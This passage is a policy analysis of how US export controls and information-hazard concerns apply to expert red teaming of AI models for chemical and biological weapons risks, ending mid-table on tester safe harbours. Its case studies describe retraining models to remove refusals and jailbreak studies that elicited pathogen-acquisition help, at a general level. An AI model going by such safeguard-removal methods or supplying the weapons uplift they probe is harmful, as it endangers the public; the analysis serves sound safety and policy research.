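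Defence articles are the items on the US Munitions List. Its Category XIV covers chemical and biological agents, and paragraph (m) covers technical data directly related to them. In its *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2016), the Department of State rewrote the category and said that the biological part now covered only "weaponized strains". Most of the pathogens concerned are also on the Commerce list. One moves to the Munitions List only if someone has altered it, genetically or physically, in a way that they know or should reasonably expect will make it more effective as a weapon. The category excludes weakened strains that can't cause disease, which is another reason for testers to prefer harmless stand-ins.

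Bloomfield and colleagues write that even informal discussion with a foreign national of how a model could help weaponize anthrax could be an ITAR export. That is possible, but it depends on how detailed the discussion is. A tester who tells a Canadian colleague that the model gave accurate help with a late stage of the work has only described what the model can do, and it is difficult to see how anyone could need that information to design a weapon. If she reads the model's answer aloud to the colleague, she has probably exported technical data.

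The chemical part of Category XIV is broader in one way, because it covers agents that nobody has modified. It lists the best-known nerve and blister agents by name and chemical family, along with some of their precursors. A chemist's transcript about a standard, unmodified agent can therefore fall under the ITAR, while a comparable transcript about an unmodified pathogen would fall under the EAR.

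Several people who commented on the 2016 rule wanted something close to a good-faith exemption. Two asked the State Department to consider the purpose of research, but it refused, partly because it had long wanted to avoid controls based on intent. Another asked it to exclude research funded by certain health and agriculture agencies, but the department called that exclusion overly broad. Four said that the select agent rules and the policy on dual-use research were already sufficient, and the department replied that those have different objectives. One commenter called the biological part of the category an "empty box", arguing that any export of a biological munition would violate the Biological Weapons Convention. The department replied that such exports can lawfully serve the development of countermeasures. That answer helps testers a little, because a protective purpose can be a good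 reason for the government to grant a licence, but they still have to apply for one.

### When reading a transcript is an export

Technical data can be exported without sending a file. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* also requires a licence to tell a foreign person about the data or let them see it. Under its *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports* section, showing the same data to another American inside the United States is not an export.

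The two sets of rules count nationality differently. Under the EAR, a deemed export counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under the ITAR, it counts as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or currently holds permanent residency. If the virologist on the fictional team had been born an Iranian citizen and later become Canadian, the EAR would treat her as Canadian, while the ITAR would treat a disclosure to her as an export to both Canada and Iran. The State Department has a general policy of refusing licences for Iran.

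Some companies may respond by allowing only US citizens to test, an option that Bloomfield and colleagues mention. Export law does not require this, because green card holders, refugees and people granted asylum also count as US persons. A company that excludes them for not being citizens may violate employment discrimination law.

Lawyers cannot prevent an export during live testing by reviewing documents afterwards. If the virologist types a question and reads the answer on her screen, any export happens at that moment, before anyone knows whether the answer belongs with transcript A, B or C. Her own question is less of a problem, because it reveals nothing new to her. The company could have the American leader sit at the keyboard and pass on only the answers that she has cleared. But the leader is not a virologist, so she would be slow to spot promising answers and poor at following them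 up, and the test might find less than an expert attacker would.

For internal use of models, Just Security recommends technology control plans, which universities and defence contractors already use. These plans specify who may see which information, and include staff screening, logs of every interaction with the model, physical and digital security, training and audits. A plan can stop unauthorised people from opening a transcript, but it does not replace any licence required for someone to read it.

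Under both sets of rules, sending or storing unclassified information is not an export if it is end-to-end encrypted to a set standard, nobody gives the keys to an unauthorised foreign person, and the sender does not store it in certain countries. A contractor can therefore store encrypted logs without a licence for each staff member, as long as the staff cannot read them. The exemption does not cover foreign staff who can read the logs.

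### Who exported the answer, and what it could cost

When a tester in London types a prompt and a server in California generates the answer, it may not be obvious who exported the answer. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority "to determine and control" sending the item out of the country. A Just Security article argues that for a closed model this is the company that developed the model and gave the user access. The user cannot be the exporter because she is the recipient.

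The tester's skill does not shift responsibility away from the company either. Civil liability for export violations is strict, meaning the government need not show that the exporter intended the violation or knew about it. Just Security notes that a company would not automatically escape liability because a user had tricked its model. The company has even less of an excuse in expert red teaming, since it invited the user to try to trick the model.

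In 2025 the maximum civil penalty per violation was about $374,000 under the EAR and about $1.27 million for most ITAR violations. In either case, the maximum was twice the value of the transaction if that was more. The government adjusts the dollar amounts for inflation. A wilful violation of either set of rules is a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

Recent cases concern hardware and software, but they show how the Commerce Department treats companies that misread complicated rules. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million, the legal maximum of twice the transaction value. According to BIS, the company's compliance staff had applied a test from import law that does not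 appear in the EAR. In June, the German manufacturer Bosch received a civil penalty of about $36 million. The Justice Department declined to prosecute Bosch, citing the company's self-reporting and cooperation.

A transcript has no obvious price, so a penalty of twice its value would be hard to calculate, and the fixed maximum would probably apply. The total could still grow quickly if the government counted each disclosure to each foreign reader as a separate violation. If a company discovers that an unauthorized person has read a transcript, it has a strong reason to report the disclosure before anyone asks.

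### Licences and exceptions

Bloomfield and colleagues say that a company can share "certain biological technologies" with nationals of Australia Group countries without a licence, and that this may be enough for a lab whose foreign staff mostly come from those countries. This exception would remove most of the difficulty under the EAR for a team of Americans, Canadians and Britons.

The Commerce Control List gives some reason for doubt. It assigns each entry to a column in a chart of countries, and the column determines who needs a licence. Technology for the precursor chemicals in entry 1C350 falls in a column that exempts Australia Group members, but technology for developing or producing listed pathogens and toxins appears to fall in a stricter column, CB 1, which requires a licence for every destination, including Canada. *Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk* cites the EAR paragraph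 that sets this requirement, 15 CFR 742.2(a)(1), when it discusses pathogens and the technology for making them. If that is right, the no-licence treatment helps the chemists on a team much more than its virologists. The authors' word "certain" allows for this difference, but a company that read only their article could easily miss it. The company should have a lawyer check the column before it relies on a team member's Canadian citizenship.

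A company that does need a licence may be able to use an exception instead. Bloomfield and colleagues write that License Exception GOV allows exports of controlled technology to foreign ministries and agencies and to international organisations that work with the United States or an allied government on counterproliferation or biodefence. The technology must be for official, not commercial, use. UK AISI is part of a British government department, so it looks like a plausible recipient. But someone would have to decide whether testing AI models counts as a biodefence programme, and whether the use is still official if the company uses the institute's findings to help prepare a product for sale. The exception could not cover the chemist, who works for the company.

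The remaining route is a licence from BIS. Bloomfield and colleagues note that one licence can last several years and allow repeated transfers to the people it names, so a company with a stable team could apply once, well before it has a model to test. But the application must describe the technology, and nobody knows beforehand what the model will produce. The company would therefore have to define the licence by subject, broadly enough to cover unexpected outputs but narrowly enough for an officer to approve. It would have to apply again whenever it hired an expert from a country, or for a subject, that the licence did not cover. It should also allow extra time, because BIS processed applications more slowly on average during 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier.

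A company has fewer choices under the ITAR. The State Department exempts many defence exports to Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom from licensing, but Bloomfield and colleagues report that these exemptions exclude controlled information about biological agents. For Australia and the United Kingdom, the exclusions are set out in an Excluded Technology List. DLA Piper's *Department of State publishes final rule finalizing AUKUS defense trade ITAR exemption* (2026) reports that the State Department did not shorten this list when it finalised the exemption for those two countries in December 2025, but did make clear that British national government departments count as authorised users. UK AISI is therefore the kind of institution that the exemption favours, but it still can't use the exemption to receive a transcript about a weaponized pathogen.

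The State Department also offers authorisations that last several years. A company usually has to register with the DDTC before applying for one, and an AI developer with no defence business may never have registered.

### The fictional team applies for permission

The leader should first check whether either set of rules covers anything in a transcript. Neither covers anything in Transcript A, because it repeats a textbook, so she can send it to anyone on the team.

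For the other two transcripts, she should check the Munitions List before the Commerce list, because with few exceptions the EAR cover only what the ITAR do not. Transcript C, on the military agent, falls under the ITAR. Whether the exclusion for published information applies to transcript B is disputed. If it does not apply, and the transcript explains how to produce a listed but unmodified pathogen, the transcript falls under the EAR. If it concerned a nerve agent instead, it would fall under the ITAR, and she would need the same permissions as for transcript C.

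Next she needs to know who will read the transcripts, where those people are, and which citizenships they have held. The table shows how many permissions she needs, assuming that the virologist and the British tester have each only ever held one citizenship.

| Reader | Transcript B (EAR) | Transcript C (ITAR) |
|---|---|---|
| American leader | None | None |
| Canadian virologist in San Francisco | None if Australia Group treatment applies, otherwise one | One |
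| Chemist from outside the Australia Group | One | One |
| British tester in London | None if Australia Group treatment or GOV applies, otherwise one | One |
| Total | One to three | Three |

Every foreign employee of the contractor who can read the logs may require another licence or agreement, although a single one could name several people. If the chemist comes from a country under a US arms embargo, the State Department will probably refuse to authorise his access, and the team will have to keep him away from transcript C.

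US controls also apply to the text after it leaves the country. If the British tester shows transcript B or C to a colleague in London who holds another nationality, that may be a further export that needs its own permission. Before applying, the leader should find out who else at the institute will read the transcripts.

A team that handles only transcript B may need a single licence, for the chemist, and could easily work without showing him the transcript, since it is about biology. Export controls are therefore a smaller obstacle for this team than the phrase "safety testing may be illegal" suggests. The obstacle is much larger for a company that tests for biological and chemical weapons together, uses dozens of experts from many countries, and starts thinking about licences two weeks before a release.

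### Supporting weapons work

Unlike everything discussed so far, one part of the EAR does not depend on a foreign recipient, so it could in theory affect the American leader working alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained when it updated its rules that Congress had directed the president to control US persons' activities in connection with chemical and biological weapons. The resulting rule, 15 CFR 744.6, forbids US persons to "support" the design, development or production of such weapons anywhere in the world without a licence. *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, as the section is titled, defines support to include performing any contract, service or employment that you know "may assist or benefit" that work.

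Bloomfield and colleagues worry that a tester who gets a model to describe steps towards a weapon might seem to have assisted in designing one. They think this is not assistance, because testing a model is fundamentally different from developing a weapon and good-faith efforts to prevent misuse should not count. But they want BIS to confirm this, since a researcher who fears prison may decline the work.

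The wording of the rule is a better defense for testers than their good faith. The rule prohibits supporting an "end use," meaning the design or production of a weapon "in or by" some country or destination. A red team's transcript goes to people who are trying to make a model safer, and there is no weapon project for it to support. The rule also requires knowledge. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, but a tester who has no reason to suspect any of her readers has no such knowledge.

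The rule's licensing provisions would also make it strange to read the rule as covering tests. No licence exception applies to this prohibition, and BIS must deny any application for support that would make a material contribution to a weapon. If drawing dangerous text out of a model counted as support, a company could never get permission for the most informative safety tests. A BIS official could reply that the words "may assist" are broad, and that a detailed transcript may assist whoever steals it. That reply would stretch the meaning of "know" considerably, since a tester who stores her transcripts carefully doesn't know that a thief will use them.

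The prohibition applies only where no other agency prohibits the activity or requires a licence for it, so the ITAR take priority for work they already cover. It matters most in the case of the suspicious chemist. If the leader comes to believe that the chemist is very probably working on a weapon and keeps helping him, she risks violating the prohibition even if all the material she gives him came from a library.

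### Liability as a reason to test

Export controls can also encourage testing. If a public model gives controlled information to a foreign user, its developer may be liable for the export, so the developer has a reason to find out what the model can produce before outsiders do. Bloomfield and colleagues make this point and want to keep the liability, but with clearer guidance and narrow exemptions for approved testers, so that companies can test for this problem without committing the same violation.

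This incentive exists in theory, particularly because liability is strict and ignorance is no defence to a civil claim, but it seems weak in practice. Just Security observes that someone who gets controlled information from a public model leaves little evidence that investigators could find independently. The government would mostly depend on the company's own logs. The recent BIS penalties that Miller & Chevalier highlights involve chips, chip-making equipment, sensors and design software, not chatbot answers.

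Testing can also worsen a company's legal position by showing it what its model will reveal. Suppose that a company reads its own version of transcript B, releases the model without fixing anything, and a foreign user then gets the same answer. Prosecutors could use the earlier transcript as evidence that the violation was wilful. Some companies would therefore be tempted not to test, which would be irresponsible and also legally risky, because a court may treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge. The liability gives companies more reason to fix a model they have tested than to test it in the first place.

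### The June 2026 letters

The argument about AI models and deemed exports was mostly theoretical until June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, regardless of what users asked them. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips used to train one. They doubt that such controls can stop the spread of advanced AI.

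The department used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular products. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) describes these letters as an informal tool that BIS has been using more often, including to restrict Nvidia's exports to China. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the letter of June 12 reportedly came after a US company told senior officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and access their full hacking abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

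Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. When the June 26 letter eased the rule for Mythos 5, Anthropic said the model was available to American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

The first letter relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also relied on 15 CFR 744.22(b), which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But they call it unprecedented to use these powers to require a licence for every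 foreign person worldwide.

They also doubt that access to a model is an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on its website, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors did not think BIS already had it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog compares models with ordinary software. The EAR's definition of a deemed export covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, which a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct source code from object code. The essay argues that if this does not make access to object code a controlled release, access to a model should not become one because its abilities can be copied through its answers. An Anthropic customer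 with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

These objections do not weaken Bloomfield and colleagues' case about testing, because it concerns what a model writes. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains that the EAR have long covered non-public technical information in electronic form. The same Harvard essay mentions the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's theory that individual answers could be controlled technology, in which case the government would not need to treat access to the model as a release. A court could strike down the letter to Anthropic and still hold that the company needed a licence to show transcript B to the chemist.

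The letters do show how quickly the government can stop an international test. If the fictional team had been using Mythos 5 on June 13, the virologist would have needed a licence to ask it anything, even a textbook question. After June 26 she could have continued only if she worked for Anthropic or one of the trusted partners. A careful company can prepare for the ordinary rules by classifying transcripts and applying for licences early, but it can't prepare in the same way for a letter that arrives in the evening and takes effect immediately.

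### Guidance, and the rules in Europe

Bloomfield and colleagues asked BIS and the DDTC for guidance on which licences suit safety tests, and for faster decisions. In an October 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI had listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for general permission to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. That is decent evidence that the problem affects real companies, though OpenAI also has an interest in lighter rules. The article names no tester whom the government has penalised. Miller & Chevalier's review of BIS's work up to mid-2026 covers chips, drones, firearms and Syria and mentions no guidance on safety testing, but it is not presented as complete. A company that wants certainty can request an advisory opinion from BIS about its own plans and ask the State Department to decide whether a particular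 item belongs on the Munitions List.

British and EU law would cause the fictional team less trouble inside the office. Britain has no general deemed export rule, so a London company can usually show controlled technology to a foreign employee in its office without a licence. It needs one if it knows, or the government has told it, that the information is meant for weapons of mass destruction outside the country. But sending listed technology abroad electronically is an export, so the British tester may need a British licence to email her own detailed findings to California.

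The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation likewise controls transmission out of the EU. It has a separate rule on "technical assistance", which includes advice, training and passing on working knowledge, even by telephone. A provider needs authorisation if the authorities have said that the items concerned may be meant for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and must notify the authorities if it knows of such a use itself. The rule can apply inside the EU when the recipient is a visitor from elsewhere. In both systems the assistance rules depend on a suspected weapons use, much as 744.6 does, so they are unlikely to restrict an honest red team.

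Export controls on technology can still apply to people whose purpose is peaceful. *Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk* cites a 2012 case in which the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing his work on genetically modified H5N1 bird flu in the journal *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence. A court ruled in 2013 that he had needed one, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling the question.

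## The view that red teaming can create the hazard it looks for

People who worry about information hazards argue that a test can add to the danger it measures, so testers should sometimes draw out less than they could. Before a test, an attacker who wants a dangerous guide has to get access to a capable model, get past its safeguards, know what to ask and recognise a good answer. After a successful test, he only needs a copy of the transcript. An export licence settles who may lawfully read the transcript, but a stolen copy is just as useful. People can hold this view without opposing all testing, since most of the argument is about how far a test should go and whether anyone set that limit beforehand.

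### Why true information can do harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes several forms of dangerous information. A *data hazard* involves specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* needs no details, because a capable developer who learns that something is possible may work out the rest. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to information that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has a huge number of options to search through, so anything that singles out the most promising ones makes the search easier. Clumsy attempts at secrecy can also draw attention, since an adversary who notices them may infer that the secret is valuable.

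Bostrom also describes how defenders can strengthen their enemies. A country that researches new weapons for its own protection produces blueprints that spies can steal. If it can't keep secrets more than about one generation of weapons ahead of its enemy, faster research may not increase its lead, and both sides may end up with more dangerous weapons. One response he suggests to such hazards is "simply to invest less in discovering and disseminating" certain kinds of information. The case for eliciting less from AI models builds on this suggestion, although his own example is a film-goer who avoids reviews so as not to learn the ending. He also thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it.

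In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018), Lewis, Millett and colleagues turned the theory into advice for biologists. They recommend judging the hazard before the work starts, because a public argument over whether to suppress a paper that is about to appear reveals to attackers which methods the experts fear most.

They suggest that information should count as highly hazardous only if it gives someone a significant capacity for harm beyond what is already widely available. Many dangerous projects need several pieces of information, and the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous because it removes the biggest obstacle. That piece may be practical know-how that scientists seldom write down. This makes red teaming awkward, because red teams deliberately test the hard steps, and developers learn very little about uplift from a model's help with the easy ones.

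Whether to publish a finding also depends on the likely attackers. If they are few and sophisticated, they can probably rediscover an easy finding themselves, so secrecy mostly hurts defenders. If they are numerous and unskilled, publicising even an easy finding can be risky, because many of them would never have found it alone. Anthropic's lower threshold, which concerns people with basic technical training, is mostly about this second group.

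### How a test adds to the danger

A test can produce new content. Transcript B, the guide that combines scattered public facts, did not exist until the team asked the model for it. How new such a text is depends on what an attacker could have found without the model, but it at least saves the attacker the work of combining the facts.

Testers also sort good answers from bad ones, by marking the model's mistakes or by repeating a question until the model answers correctly. The ten best answers from a thousand attempts are much more useful to an attacker than the full unsorted set.

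Even a team that leaks nothing can draw attention to a neglected idea. Lewis and colleagues give two examples. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in Geneva, Japan concluded that they considered such weapons useful, and started its own program. Decades later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to do the same. A company could have a similar effect by announcing which kind of weapon its model helps with most, even if it published no transcripts.

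Red teaming can also give the testers themselves hazardous knowledge. A company can delete a transcript, but the chemist who read it still remembers the answer. The company hired him because he already had part of the knowledge needed to make a weapon, and he may leave the job with some of the rest. A background check covers only his conduct up to the time of the check.

Retrained models may be the most serious by-product of red teaming, because anyone who steals one can get help with whatever step they are stuck on. Further training in biology makes the model even more useful to a thief. The company also has a reason to keep the retrained model after the test, so that it can compare the next model with it.

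### Three tests and what the testers withheld

Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published the best-known case in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The team took a drug-discovery company's software, which normally steers away from molecules it predicts to be toxic, and had it steer towards them instead. It proposed thousands of toxic molecules, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that it predicted to be even more toxic.

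The team made none of these molecules and did not examine whether anyone could. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that Urbina and Ekins wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line by running the program, and went no further. They left details of their method out of the paper, although the journal's reviewers could see them. Ekins writes in his slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, that the Swiss institute that had invited the work approved the text before submission, and that the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more. Urbina and colleagues wrote that they could easily erase the molecules but "cannot delete the knowledge of how to recreate them".

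Some readers thought the alarm excessive. In *A different shade of grey*, the data scientist Chris von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear of AI inventing chemical weapons "unreasonable", given how many we already have. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, accepted the result as a wake-up call but noted that an attacker would find traditional agents easier because the routes to them are known and partly published. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of cancer drug research, concludes more narrowly that the team showed how easily someone can redirect such software. The team did not show that any particular new molecule is toxic.

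If that is right, the team withheld the data but published the idea, which may have been more important. Ekins lists talks at the Australia Group and other official bodies, a telephone call from the FBI, and coverage in newspapers and magazines around the world. Policymakers learned about the danger from this publicity, and anyone else who read the news could learn about it at the same time. He asks in the same slides whether the work should have been done at all.

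The second case also involves an older model, Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, asked 17 people to pose as terrorists and find out how to obtain a virus from a past pandemic. Some knew no biology, and others were graduate students in the field. They questioned both the original model and a version that outside developers had retrained to remove its refusals. The original almost always refused openly malicious requests, which the retrained version almost always tried to answer. After one to three hours, nobody had everything they needed, though one participant came very close. No group worked with the internet alone, so the experiment can't show how much the model added.

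The researchers chose a virus that they thought had about a 95% chance of not spreading today, because most people have some immunity to its descendants. They redacted the key information from their paper and left out the detailed chat logs, but said they would consider sharing the logs with readers who had legitimate reasons.

But their test also created new materials. To grade the participants, the researchers privately mapped several ways to obtain the virus and wrote a checklist of the information each one required. Whenever participants missed a key item, the researchers asked the retrained model for it themselves, and each time it could answer if asked the right question. They ended up with a more complete set of answers than any participant had. They also estimated that a user who could recognise and ignore false answers could get through the easiest route in 30 minutes, while their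 participants lost considerable time to invented facts and citations. The difference gives a rough idea of how much an expert's corrections would help someone who stole them.

In the most recent of the three cases, OpenAI deliberately made a more dangerous version of its own product. It was preparing to release gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone could download and alter. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars could do with the larger model. They trained it to stop refusing requests, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology, with specialised data and access to a web browser. They did a similar exercise for hacking.

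On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model beat o3, an earlier OpenAI model, by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of its "High" threshold for helping novices with known biological threats. The two models scored about the same overall on four outside tests. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss in August 2025, but they are weak evidence about the open models released since. Wallace and colleagues did not release the retrained weights, and they described the training only in general terms because the details could help an attacker repeat it.

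OpenAI's plan to publish the original weights reduced the danger of keeping a retrained copy. Anyone with enough money and skill could have done similar training after the release, so stealing the copy would only have saved a thief that effort. If the results had been alarming enough for OpenAI to cancel the release, the retrained copy would have been much more dangerous to keep.

### A rule for deciding whether to test

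Lewis and colleagues advise researchers to ask how much new information would help good actors and how much it would help bad ones. They do not give a formula, but for a red team their advice comes down to something like this. The team should test when

B > p × H

where B is the harm that fixes are expected to avert, p is the chance of a leak, and H is the harm that a leak would add.

In an example with invented numbers, a company expects a test to lead to fixes that avert 10 units of harm. It puts the chance of a leak at 2% and the harm from one at 200 units, so the expected harm is 4 units and the company should run the test. If a leak would instead do 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm is 20 units and the company should not run the test unless it can get the chance of a leak below 1%, for example by storing the results more securely. But if the company intends to release the model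 unchanged whatever the testers find, the test has no benefit and isn't worth running, however securely the results are stored.

H covers only the harm that a leak *adds*. While a model is public and poorly protected, a leaked transcript adds fairly little, because an attacker can get much the same answer by asking the model. Once the company fixes the weakness, the old transcript may be the easiest remaining source, so a test that leads to a fix can make its own records more dangerous.

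The rule also applies to each further step of a test. A company may delay a release after seeing the first transcript that shows a serious weakness, but a tenth transcript of the same weakness probably changes nothing and is one more document that could be stolen.

Nobody knows these quantities well, and the two sides can draw opposite conclusions from that. Lewis and colleagues say that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating a hazard tends to do more harm than overestimating it. But they add that information which clarifies the hazard is very valuable, and red teams are supposed to provide it. The rule of caution also leaves out the value of a reassuring result, which may let a company offer a useful model with fewer restrictions.

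Before it hires anyone, a company can ask what it would do differently after each possible result. Anthropic already acts as though Mythos 5.1 crosses its lower threshold, so more evidence that the model does would change little. Evidence about the higher threshold could change much more, so the case for collecting it is stronger.

### The unilateralist's curse

The rule assumes a single decision-maker, but many companies, institutes and independent researchers test similar models, and any of them can publish. Suppose ten groups have the same dangerous finding, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly releasing it. The chance that all ten hold back is about 60% (0.95^10), so the chance that at least one releases it is about 40%. With 14 groups, it is slightly more than half. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*. When any group can act alone, the outcome depends on the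 group most inclined to act, even if most of the others judge correctly.

An Australian virus experiment published in 2001 may be an example. A modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, and readers of the paper feared that someone could change smallpox in the same way. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of other researchers who got surprising and possibly dangerous results, destroyed their virus stocks and published nothing. If any of those results resembled the Australian one, keeping it secret achieved nothing once somebody else published.

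Experts still disagree about whether publishing the paper was a mistake. Some think it was useful because it showed that vaccines alone would not be enough and prompted work on smallpox drugs. The curse only concerns releases that are mistakes. If a release would do more good than harm, it helps that one group willing to publish is enough, even when nine others are too cautious.

The 40% figure also depends on the groups making their mistakes independently. Groups that rely on the same advisers will tend to make the same mistakes, which brings the figure closer to 5%. Before publishing, a group can ask others who may have similar findings. If they have stayed silent about those findings, the group can take that as a hint that it has overlooked a danger. More careful review inside each group would also reduce the risk. If each group's chance of error fell to 1%, the chance of at least one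 of the ten making a mistake would be just under 10%.

### Ways to elicit less, and what they can miss

A team that accepts this argument can start with proxy tasks, as OpenAI did in most of its tests of gpt-oss. In one test, scientists wrote out ordinary laboratory procedures they had used that were not online, introduced mistakes, and asked what had gone wrong. If those questions leaked, the test would lose its value, but an attacker would gain little.

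Ackerman and colleagues make the usual reply that a proxy can miss the ability it is meant to indicate. Wallace and colleagues list their reliance on harmless proxies as a limitation of their study. They also warn that limited training data and simple tools may have led them to underestimate the model.

Testers who decline to retrain a model, for fear that someone might steal the retrained copy, can miss even more of what the model can do. On a set of questions about creating biological threats, the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI meant to release scored zero because it refused to answer. After retraining, it scored higher than OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

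Another restraint is to stop once the model has crossed a threshold that the team fixed in advance. The team might agree, for instance, to stop after two answers that two experts each rate at 2 or higher. The team loses little by stopping after such a result, provided that the company will act on it. Stopping after a failure is much riskier, because the tester may have failed to draw out something the model can do. If Gopal and colleagues had stopped when none of their participants succeeded, they would not have learned that the model could supply the missing information, though they could perhaps have shown this with fewer of the missing items. A team that stops at a lower threshold does not learn whether the model would cross a higher one, so it needs a separate stopping point for each decision the company has to make.

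Splitting the work among testers keeps any one person from seeing every piece. Lewis and colleagues' account of puzzles supports this, since one piece is less hazardous when many of the others remain unknown. But the company often wants to measure the model's ability to combine the pieces. Transcript B is dangerous because it combines them, and somebody has to read all of it to find that out. Splitting is easier when a project has separate stages that different experts can grade. Even then, someone has to put the grades together, and the company may need to hire more people, each of whom could leak a part.

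The last restraint is never to confirm a dangerous answer in a laboratory. A team that follows it avoids the select agent rules and the risk of an accident, but never learns for certain whether the answer works. Urbina's team accepted that uncertainty, so critics could easily object that nobody had shown the new molecules were as toxic as predicted. Answering that objection would have meant making unknown nerve agents, and the team's main point did not depend on doing so.

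Withholding information can also leave a false alarm uncorrected. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence until someone could develop a treatment. That limited the number of groups able to work on one. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacteria, they found that an existing antitoxin did work, according to Lewis and colleagues. Outsiders will find it just as hard to catch a mistake if an AI company announces a frightening result and gives them nothing to check.

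Sharing findings with only a few people may avoid some of this. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, note that with some ideas, telling one key researcher achieves almost all the benefit and avoids most of the risk. For a red team, that person might be whoever can fix the model, along with an outside expert who can check the finding. The outside expert matters because companies have their own reasons to prefer silence. Bostrom warns that policies to restrict information have often served special interests. A company that elicits less from its model will usually find fewer problems with it, and can present its limited testing as caution.

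### What the fictional team should leave undone

Before the test starts, the leader should ask the company which results would make it delay the release or add safeguards, and base her stopping points on the answer. She should also agree with the company on a date for deleting the helpful-only model, or at least on who must approve keeping it.

Suppose transcript B turns up on the second day and two experts rate it at 3. If that is enough for the company to strengthen its filters, she should end that line of questioning and not ask the model to fill in what the guide still lacks. If the company replies that the result might be a fluke, she can try to reproduce it with a harmless organism before she produces another dangerous text.

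Transcript C is harder to justify. A state weapons program could make more use of information about a military agent than a novice could, but it may already have much of that information. If the company's only open question is whether the model helps novices, no decision depends on transcript C, so under the rule the team should not produce it. The leader would then also not need the three permissions required before her foreign colleagues can read it.

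## The view that testers need legal protection and open results

Advocates for independent testers are more concerned that models will be tested too little than that testers will draw out too much weapons knowledge. They argue that legal uncertainty deters outsiders, so most testing happens inside the companies that sell the models. Because the results are kept secret, the public has to rely on those companies' accounts of what the tests found. A company may miss a weakness that an outsider would have caught, or it may find one and understate it.

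These advocates want legal protection for good-faith testing, and want companies to publish enough for others to check the results. Protection can take several forms, and a tester with the wrong kind may be no safer than before.

### Who can protect a tester, and from what

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies to promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research, a commitment called a *safe harbour*. Testers risk suspension because asking a model for help with a weapon breaks the company's usage policy, and an automatic filter can't easily distinguish a tester from an attacker. The image company Midjourney, for example, suspended the artist Reid Southen's account while he was checking whether its model reproduced film stills.

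In a follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) explained in more detail what researchers should do in return, such as following rules of engagement and reporting flaws on a standard form. They also proposed a shared centre to pass reports between companies, since a prompt that gets past one model's safeguards may work on others.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the AI Act, contains a similar promise. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators meet certain conditions, such as not intentionally using their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety. A company could dispute whether a biosecurity tester had met that condition.

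A company that promises not to sue testers gives up only its own claims, so the promise does not stop a prosecutor or replace an export licence. The company has to obey the same laws. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the ban on supporting weapons work in the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) applies to US companies as well as individuals, even when nothing involved is otherwise subject to export controls. If a company invites a researcher in Brazil to probe its model and the model gives her controlled information, the company may have made an unlicensed export, even though it has promised not to sue her.

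An agency such as BIS can authorise an export, or say in writing that nobody needs a licence for it. A legislature can go further and create a defence to a crime, which courts must apply.

| Protection | Who gives it | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
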